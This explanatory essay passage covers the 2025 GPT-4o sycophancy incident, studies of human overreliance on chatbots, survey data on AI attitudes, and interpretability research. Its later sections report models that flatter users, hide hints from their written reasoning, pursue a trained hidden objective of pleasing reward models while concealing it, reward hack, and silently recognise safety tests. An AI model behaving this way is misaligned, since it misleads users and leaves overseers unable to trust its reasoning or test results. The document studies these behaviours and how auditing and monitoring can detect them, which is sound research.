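OpenAI starts from a model already trained on text and adjusts it in two stages. First it trains the model to imitate ideal answers written by people or by other models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight that determines how much it counts.

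The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the existing signals score a frank answer 3 points higher than a flattering one. Two proposed changes would each add 2 points to the flattering answer. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 1 point, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 1 point, and training starts to favour flattery.

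OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Although it had the model's weights, training data and settings, it could not say with confidence which change had caused the problem. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before release, OpenAI also tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and general chat, and checked its safety, mainly against malicious users. It gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use each one. Expert staff also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".

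The model generally did well on the fixed questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

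A few testers' vague unease is weak evidence, and a company that delayed every release because of it would release very little. But the A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Training had rewarded the model for answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-ups, so the result would have looked good whether the model had become more useful or only more flattering. The chest X-ray networks had a similar problem when researchers tested them on images from the hospitals that had supplied their training data.

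### Four days in April

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Its answers flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

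By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI had kept the old model, it could fix the fault without finding it in the network.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. One simple test would be to ask a model the same factual questions twice, once neutrally and once after stating a wrong opinion, and count how often the answer changes to match. But this would not reveal whether the model also praises bad poems or encourages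 someone to quit a job in anger. As with the pneumonia network, testers can only look for the faults they think of, and OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything.

### What a thumbs-up is evidence of

People may approve of an answer because it is right or because it pleases them. How much a thumbs-up reveals depends on how often users also approve of bad answers:

P(sound | thumbs-up) = P(thumbs-up | sound) × P(sound) / P(thumbs-up)

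Suppose 70 of 100 answers are sound and the other 30 are wrong but flattering. Users who can test the answers, for example by running a piece of code, might approve of 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the flattering ones. That makes 56 + 6 = 62 thumbs-ups, 90% of them for sound answers. Users who can't test the answers might approve of 80% of the sound ones and 90% of the flattering ones. That makes 56 + 27 = 83 thumbs-ups, 67% of them for sound answers. Since 70% of all the answers are sound, a thumbs-up from the second group is slight evidence that an answer is wrong.

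A thumbs-down is often more useful, and OpenAI notes that it usually means something went wrong. But users can give either rating as soon as they read an answer, while the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on this short-term feedback.

### Updates that users cannot see

By the time OpenAI withdrew the April update, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. It did not actively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

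*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses what happens when users cannot understand why a system gives a different output for the same input after an update. People learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading without their noticing. Someone who had learned over months that ChatGPT would criticise a weak plan might have taken its praise in late April as a sign that the plan was good.

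On the OpenAI forum, another user asked for "a simple change log" before each update and a way to postpone or decline it. A log would probably not have revealed the flattery, because OpenAI did not know about it and had no test for it. The log could have listed only the new feedback signal and the other intended changes. The option to keep the old version would have been more useful, because users could have asked both versions the same question. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of mammogram software in this way, but ordinary ChatGPT users had only the new version.

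Ferrario and Hatherley propose notifying users when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. They reject announcing every change, since most users would ignore such frequent notices, and they reject stopping updates, because a model that stays the same performs worse as the world changes. Under their proposal, a company could, for instance, test each update on the same 1,000 prompts in which the user is mistaken, and issue a notice if the share of answers that agree with the user rises by more than five percentage points. This would have worked in April 2025 only if OpenAI had already thought to measure agreement.

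### Whether people can tell good answers from bad

Companies could rely more on users' approval if users were good at recognising wrong answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some groups saw difficult multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

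The researchers also recorded each model's confidence, which participants could not see. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model assigns to the option it chose out of four. They used the AUC to measure how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing.

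In a second experiment, some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and others with only a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which ones were correct. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Wording that expressed doubt lowered participants' confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones in cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence. However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you don't know the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time.

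These models are old and the questions were hard for non-experts, so the exact figures may not apply to everyday use. But people can also be too confident when checking facts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged factual claims using an AI explanation or retrieved evidence, and their average confidence was above 0.6 out of 1 even when they were wrong.

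### Following wrong answers to simple puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles whose answers people can check without special knowledge. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost €11 together, and the notebook costs €10 more than the pen. The first answer that comes to mind for the pen is €1, but then the notebook would cost €11 and the total would be €12. The pen costs €0.50 and the notebook €10.50.

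In the first of three studies, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Those with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and getting more wrong answers from it did not significantly lower their confidence.

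The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones many people would have given anyway. Participants without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. Comparing scores with and without the chatbot is a better measure of its effect. The third study made the same comparison for people who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right:

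| Participants | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no pay per answer or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, pay per answer and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first study, access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time raised the average score from 45.8% to about 51%. If people had used other chatbots the same way, one that was right only 36% of the time would have been enough to match their score without a chatbot. Relying on the chatbot was therefore reasonable on average, although people could have done much better by checking its answers.

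Pay and feedback made people more careful. Those who received them rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. But a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered their score by about 19 points, compared with 12 in the other group, because they were also better at solving the puzzles alone. When the chatbot was wrong half the time, they did no better than they had without it. The comparison is rough because each participant in this study solved only one puzzle without AI.

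Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The results fit this description, but Shaw and Nave count anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered. That would include someone who thought hard about the notebook, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed.

### How often people say they check

Surveys suggest that few users check everything an AI tells them. According to National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 17.4% of AI users said they always verify its answers, as did 14% of daily users. About 12% of users said they rarely or never verify them. Fewer than half of users said they look at the sources an AI cites, and 72% use Google when they want to check an answer.

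These figures are self-reported, and people may claim to check more than they do. The figures also don't show whether people check the right answers. Someone who mostly asks for dinner ideas would waste time by always checking, while a person who verifies only one answer in 20 may be doing well if that one concerns a drug dose. Choosing which answers to check seems difficult, since Steyvers and colleagues' participants could barely tell which ones were likely to be wrong. People could still choose by what is at stake, which they usually know better than the chance of an error.

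### Widespread use and poor opinions

More than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots at least occasionally, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026). Far fewer Americans, 16%, expect AI to have a positive effect on society.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five 2026 surveys of randomly sampled American adults. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. In a later Quinnipiac poll, 73% were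 at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC research centre, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Most Democrats and most Republicans chose "too quickly".

It is less clear whether opinion is still getting worse. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026. But Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, after two years of improving attitudes.

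Opinions also vary by region. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that almost equal numbers of people were excited and nervous about AI, and that many were both. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons were nervous, compared with an average of 50% across all the countries, and that only 29% said they were excited.

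Using AI more does not seem to reassure people. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more afraid of AI's effects. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Americans' familiarity with AI and their negative feelings about it have risen together. Neither result shows that using AI or learning about it causes fear, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways and Americans have also been reacting to data centre construction. In Pew's surveys, concern was about the same in 2026 as in 2024, although chatbot use had grown by half.

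People can rely on AI without thinking well of it. Most of these surveys asked about AI's effects on society or the speed of its development, not whether people believed a chatbot's answers. An accountant might expect AI to destroy accounting jobs and still use it every day because it is quick and usually right. People may also trust AI for some tasks and not others. In the AP-NORC poll, only 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the coming election, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

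### Whether distrust leads to checking

Someone who distrusts AI in general still has to work out which answers to check. If a participant in Steyvers and colleagues' study had lowered every confidence rating by 20 points, the ratings might have been closer to the model's true accuracy. But the answers would have stayed in the same order, so the participant would have been no better at choosing which ones to check.

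Some people who distrust AI avoid it. In Shaw and Nave's second study, participants who used the chatbot at most once had less trust in AI than those who used it more often. They did about as well on the puzzles as people without AI, whether the chatbot's answers were right or wrong, so they avoided its mistakes but also missed its help. Among participants who did consult the chatbot, those with less trust in AI were less likely to follow it. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so a participant's experience with the chatbot could have affected it.

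In the third study, pay and feedback made people more discerning rather than more distrustful in general. People rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed slightly more of its right ones, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. The study does not show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. Outside a laboratory, nobody tells users after each question whether the chatbot was right, so feedback would be harder to provide.

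It is also unclear whether people become more careful when they know that a system is complex or that nobody can explain it. They might check its answers more closely, or they might assume that such a system knows better than they do. Related evidence is mixed. Shaw and Nave cite earlier research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, and other research in which people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people trusted an answer less when its wording expressed doubt and more when the explanation was longer. But these experiments varied the wording and length of the explanations, not what participants knew about the system's inner workings. Testing the effect of opacity would require giving two groups the same answers and telling only one group that nobody can fully explain how the system produced them.

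## What a language model computes and what it says it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When researchers asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculation inside the network and found that it had instead estimated the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two.

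A user would have had no reason to doubt the explanation, since carrying the 1 is a correct way to add. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them because training strengthens whatever method produces the right next word, so nothing in training makes the explanation match the method.

### How the researchers traced the sum

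A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so examining the units one by one reveals little. Researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the model's activity using 30 million replacement units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9.

They gave the model the sum and recorded which features became active. Then they calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, dropped the weak contributions, and grouped features that did similar jobs. To find out what a feature responded to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where it was active. The result was a diagram with two main paths:

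- On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
- On the precise path, features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone. But if the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

The precise path relies on a memorised table of digit pairs, such as 6 and 9, and a little algebra shows why the network needs one. A unit responds only if the sum of its weighted inputs is positive. Suppose one unit tried to detect sums of 5 directly, so that it responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Write a for the contribution of the first number and b for that of the second. Then:

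(a1 + b4) + (a2 + b3) = (a1 + b3) + (a2 + b4)

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the unit would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network avoids this by first detecting particular pairs, then grouping the pairs with the same result in a later layer.

The diagram describes the replacement network, which might work differently from the original model. The researchers therefore suppressed groups of features in the original to see whether its answer changed as the diagram predicted. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92 (6 + 6 = 12), so the diagram's account is good but not exact.

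The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum. In one list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose publication year is 1959 plus the volume number. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, it predicted 1998.

### What the tracing left out

Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how the model recognises that a journal reference calls for addition. They also took for granted attention, the mechanism a language model uses to move information from one word to another. This can leave out the interesting part of an explanation. When the model had to pick the year the Second World War ended, the diagram traced its answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, B, but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

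The replacement network also doesn't reproduce all of the original's activity. The researchers include the missing part in their diagrams as "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Anthropic said that a person needed a few hours at the time to understand the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words.

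Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and propose that the models add by turning it like the hand of a clock. On a clock face with ten hours, moving 9 hours on from 6 lands on 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. The two accounts may describe much the same calculation, since a helix also tracks both the last digit and the rough size. But if two careful groups can describe 36 + 59 so differently, an explanation of why a model refused someone a loan will also depend on the method used to produce it.

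### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its account of the sum after giving the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in a chain of thought, and can use that text to reach the answer. That makes a chain of thought better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still leave out what decided the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. The design is simple. A model answers a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer changes to that option, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

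disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make a model exploit hints more often, and its reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

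Young ran a larger version in March 2026 with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. They changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
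|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

A person who reads these models' reasoning is therefore more likely to notice when a model used a stolen answer key than when it deferred to a professor. Deference is probably the more common problem in everyday use, because people often mention what they already believe.

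The percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier rate, and Young suggests that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain much of the difference. Young also tried searching the reasoning for keywords, then using other models to judge unclear cases. With this method, the disclosure rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while the stricter method counted only reasoning that presented the answer as depending on the professor. A model can mention the professor's view but argue for the same answer on chemical grounds, leading the reader to think it chose the answer because of the chemistry.

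Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answer in about 28.6%. Young interprets this gap as a sign that models systematically suppress mention of the hint. That seems too strong, since the prompt asked only for a choice between four options, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

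Later work has found the same behaviour and some ways to reduce it. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), seven versions of a model all replaced a correct answer to a number puzzle with a wrong one from the hint. Most then made up a justification, but two specially trained versions acknowledged the hint, so a reader could see why they gave the wrong answer.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research in which leading models gave contradictory answers to paired questions, such as "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Each answer may come with sensible reasoning, and a user who asks only one of the questions will not see the contradiction.

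### When written reasoning is good evidence

Readable reasoning makes people less inclined to look further because reading it feels like checking. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgement. Reasoning can also look responsible while the model does something other than its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents. In one set of tests, an older Claude model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation, and then misrepresented the source. Someone who read that reasoning without the original instruction would think the model was being careful and would not see that it had replaced its task with another.

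A correct answer does not show that a model's stated reasoning is genuine. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. It also found that the final answer tended to follow less faithfully from the reasoning when the model was uncertain, which is when a reader would most like to rely on the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps, corrects it without writing the correction down, and still gives the right answer.

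Written reasoning is most credible when the model could not have done the task without it. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next word. For a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. On easier questions, models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

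A practical way to tell these cases apart is to change the input and see what else changes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and included a user's claim to have got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though it is about 0.755. Tracing showed that the model had divided 4 by 5, so it had derived the calculation from the answer the calculation was supposed to support. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. In an easier problem involving the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever the user suggested.

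Anyone with a chatbot can run this test by asking the same question several times and suggesting a different answer each time, though the test reveals only the influences that the user thinks to vary.

A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it may reveal dangerous behaviour without reflecting everything the model computes. A monitor does not need to see the whole of a harmful plan if the chain of thought includes enough of it to act on.

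This protection may weaken as models improve, because a stronger model needs to write down less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The hint tests do not measure this directly, because they count what a model leaves out of its written reasoning.

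### A model with a hidden aim

A model's written reasoning is least helpful when training has taught the model to leave something out of it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to keep a secret about reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training and can give high scores for odd reasons, such as flattery.

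The researchers trained a language model on fictional documents about a study that had discovered many such preferences. One was for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. They then trained the model to satisfy some of the preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to satisfy preferences that it had encountered only in the documents. For example, when it wrote a poem, it would add a second verse about writing the poem. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

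In ordinary use, the model seemed like a helpful chatbot with a few quirks. A user who asked about law schools got five sensible names, followed by a reminder to call 911 if they witnessed a crime. If the user asked about its motives, the model did not reveal them.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Between them, they searched the training data, looked for revealing features inside the network and tried to provoke behaviour that would expose the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer can, and did not find the aim.

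This is encouraging for inspection, but the exercise was easier than a real audit in some ways. The teams had a reason to be suspicious, and the training data contained documents describing the preferences the model was exploiting. A company whose model picks up a bad aim by accident may have no such documents to find. There were also few teams, so the fourth team's failure could partly reflect the people on it.

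Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the aim worked. They found a feature that represented the reward models' preferences as the fictional study described them. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, regardless of subject, but in only one of the 100 when the same messages were not formatted as a conversation. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%, and cut mentions of 911 in the law school example from 42% of replies to 6%.

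When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence on its answer came through paths that didn't involve those features. Training seems to have built a direct habit of recommending chocolate, in addition to the general aim. Suppressing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so someone who looked only at that result would have overestimated how much the features contributed to the recommendation.

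### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic's newer tools are designed to avoid the hours of labelling and diagram reading. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools helped researchers but "don't speak for themselves", because a trained person still had to interpret their output. The new method produces ordinary sentences.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy learns to turn the model's activations, the numbers inside it at a given moment, into a written description. The second learns to recover the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

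Suppose the activations are (3, −1, 2) and the second copy recovers (2.8, −1.1, 2.1). The squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. If the description leaves out whatever the third number represents and the second copy guesses 0 for it, the total rises to 4.05. The pair therefore does better when the description contains the information in the numbers. The same is true of real activations, which are much longer lists.

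Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that this happened on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, according to the descriptions, but in less than 1% of real conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it does elsewhere, in which case the test score would be a poor guide to how it treats users.

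The method also helped in artificial audits, where AI agents using it to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than agents with other tools. These agents could succeed without the model's training data, which all three successful human teams had.

However, training rewards a description for helping to recover the numbers, not for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative, and they checked their main findings with independent methods. Without such checks, readers would again be relying on a language model's fluent prose, and a plausible description could discourage further inspection, as a plausible chain of thought does.

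In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Full explanations had proved difficult, while turning a model's internal activity into text was proving practical. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its working models on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems.

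### Whether partial understanding is enough

On a hopeful view, holding someone accountable for a model rarely requires a complete explanation of it. An investigator usually asks something narrower, such as whether the model internally represented its behaviour as cheating or whether its answer came from a hint. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes to detect this signal as the model works. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, and it needs little enough computation to run all the time.

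Goodfire also argues that networks are less tangled than researchers assumed, and testingthewaters (2026) summarises its evidence in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and most units seemed to have a single function that a person could describe. If that holds for the largest models, researchers might be able to interpret many units directly, without first training a replacement network. testingthewaters finds the work convincing but points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the leading companies' models, because their designs are secret. Removing the activations could also have a large effect on rare behaviour, which investigators are often looking for, even if the average error rises only slightly.

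Sceptics of interpretability tools can cite *Would this change your answer?*, which compared predictions about how a model would behave under changed conditions. Predictors with the tools did no better than those with only the conversation transcript, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. The test used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the tools may do better on models whose transcripts reveal less. Still, interesting descriptions do not show that a tool is useful unless it also improves on reading the transcript.

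Finding a fault is also easier than ruling one out. Researchers using circuit tracing could show that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's answer, because they could change the features involved and watch the result. They could not show that the model never does so on other inputs. A regulator deciding whether a model is fit to assess welfare claims would want assurance that it doesn't have such faults, and no current tool provides that. For a single disputed decision, though, tracing that one case may be enough, provided someone has kept the model and the exact input.

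Better tools would not settle who gets to use them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Ball objects that Amodei wants more time to understand the models but does not name anyone the company would have to explain them to.

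Anthropic has released the code for its text-producing method, along with trained versions for several popular open models, so outsiders can check how well it works on those. To use it on Claude, they would need Claude's activations, which customers do not receive.

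## Hurricane forecasts and proofs that can be checked from outside

A forecaster who uses Google DeepMind's hurricane model can't find out why it predicts that a storm will turn north, but will see within days whether the storm turned. In September 2026 a system of AI agents solved a famous problem in mathematics, and a computer program checked every step of the proof. In both cases people could test the output without understanding how the system produced it.

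### How the hurricane model learns

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that represents the weather on a global grid of points about 28 km apart. Each point has 84 numbers for quantities such as temperature and wind at various heights. A neural network uses the weather now and six hours ago to predict the weather six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, and 60 such steps make a 15-day forecast. Physics-based models also move forward in steps, but they calculate each step from the equations of fluid motion and heat.

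The network learned from about 20 terabytes of past global weather and from a database of nearly 5,000 storms that takes up only about 10 megabytes. The storm records matter because a 28 km grid blurs a hurricane's strongest winds. The researchers turned each record into a map whose value at a distance of d kilometres from the storm's centre is

exp(−d² / (2 × 120²))

This gives 1 at the centre, 0.61 at 120 km and almost 0 at 400 km. The network learned to predict these maps, and similar ones for wind speed, along with the rest of the weather. A simple tracking program then reads the storm's position and strength from the predicted maps.

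Random noise inside the network makes each run produce a different possible future. Training compares two runs at a time with what really happened:

score = (|x1 − y| + |x2 − y|)/2 − |x1 − x2|/2

Here x1 and x2 could be two predicted wind speeds and y the real one, and a lower score is better. Predictions of 90 and 110 knots score 0 if the wind reaches 100 knots and 10 if it reaches 120. Two predictions of 100 knots score 0 and 20 in the same cases. The formula therefore rewards the network for spreading its predictions when the outcome is uncertain. Wild guessing still tends to score badly, because both guesses often land far from the real speed on the same side.

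### How large the errors are

For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km. The leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), was off by 370 km, and GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, by 335 km. In three-day forecasts, the new model's wind-speed error was 3.75 knots smaller than HAFS's, an American physics-based model built for hurricanes. Alet and colleagues trained the model only on data from before the year they tested it on.

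These averages include only cases in which every model predicted a storm. In the published reviews (*Peer Review File*), one of the journal's referees warned that this rule favours cautious models that miss many storms but do well on the few they predict. Alet and colleagues also ran tests that included storms that had not yet formed. The same referee had independently evaluated a version of the model on live forecasts, which are harder than standard tests, and found that it predicted intensity better than existing models.

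The official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), written by specialists, are harder to beat than any single model. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts of the 2025 Atlantic season, with the official forecasts second, and that it beat the official intensity forecasts over most time ranges. The NHC describes the model's advantage on track as slight and limited to short-range forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model again had smaller average track errors than the official forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September. The specialists could see the model's predictions when they wrote their own, so these results don't compare AI with people working without it.

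Forecasters usually blend several models, and a new model adds most to the blend if its mistakes differ from those of the others. Suppose two models have typical errors of 100 km and no consistent bias. The typical error of their average is

100 × √((1 + ρ)/2)

where ρ measures how closely their errors go together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.9, averaging cuts the error only to 97 km, but if ρ is 0.3, it cuts it to 81 km. Alet and colleagues found that their model's errors were often less like those of the physics-based models than those models' errors were like one another. Adding it to the NHC's blends reduced track errors by 28% on average and intensity errors by 6%.

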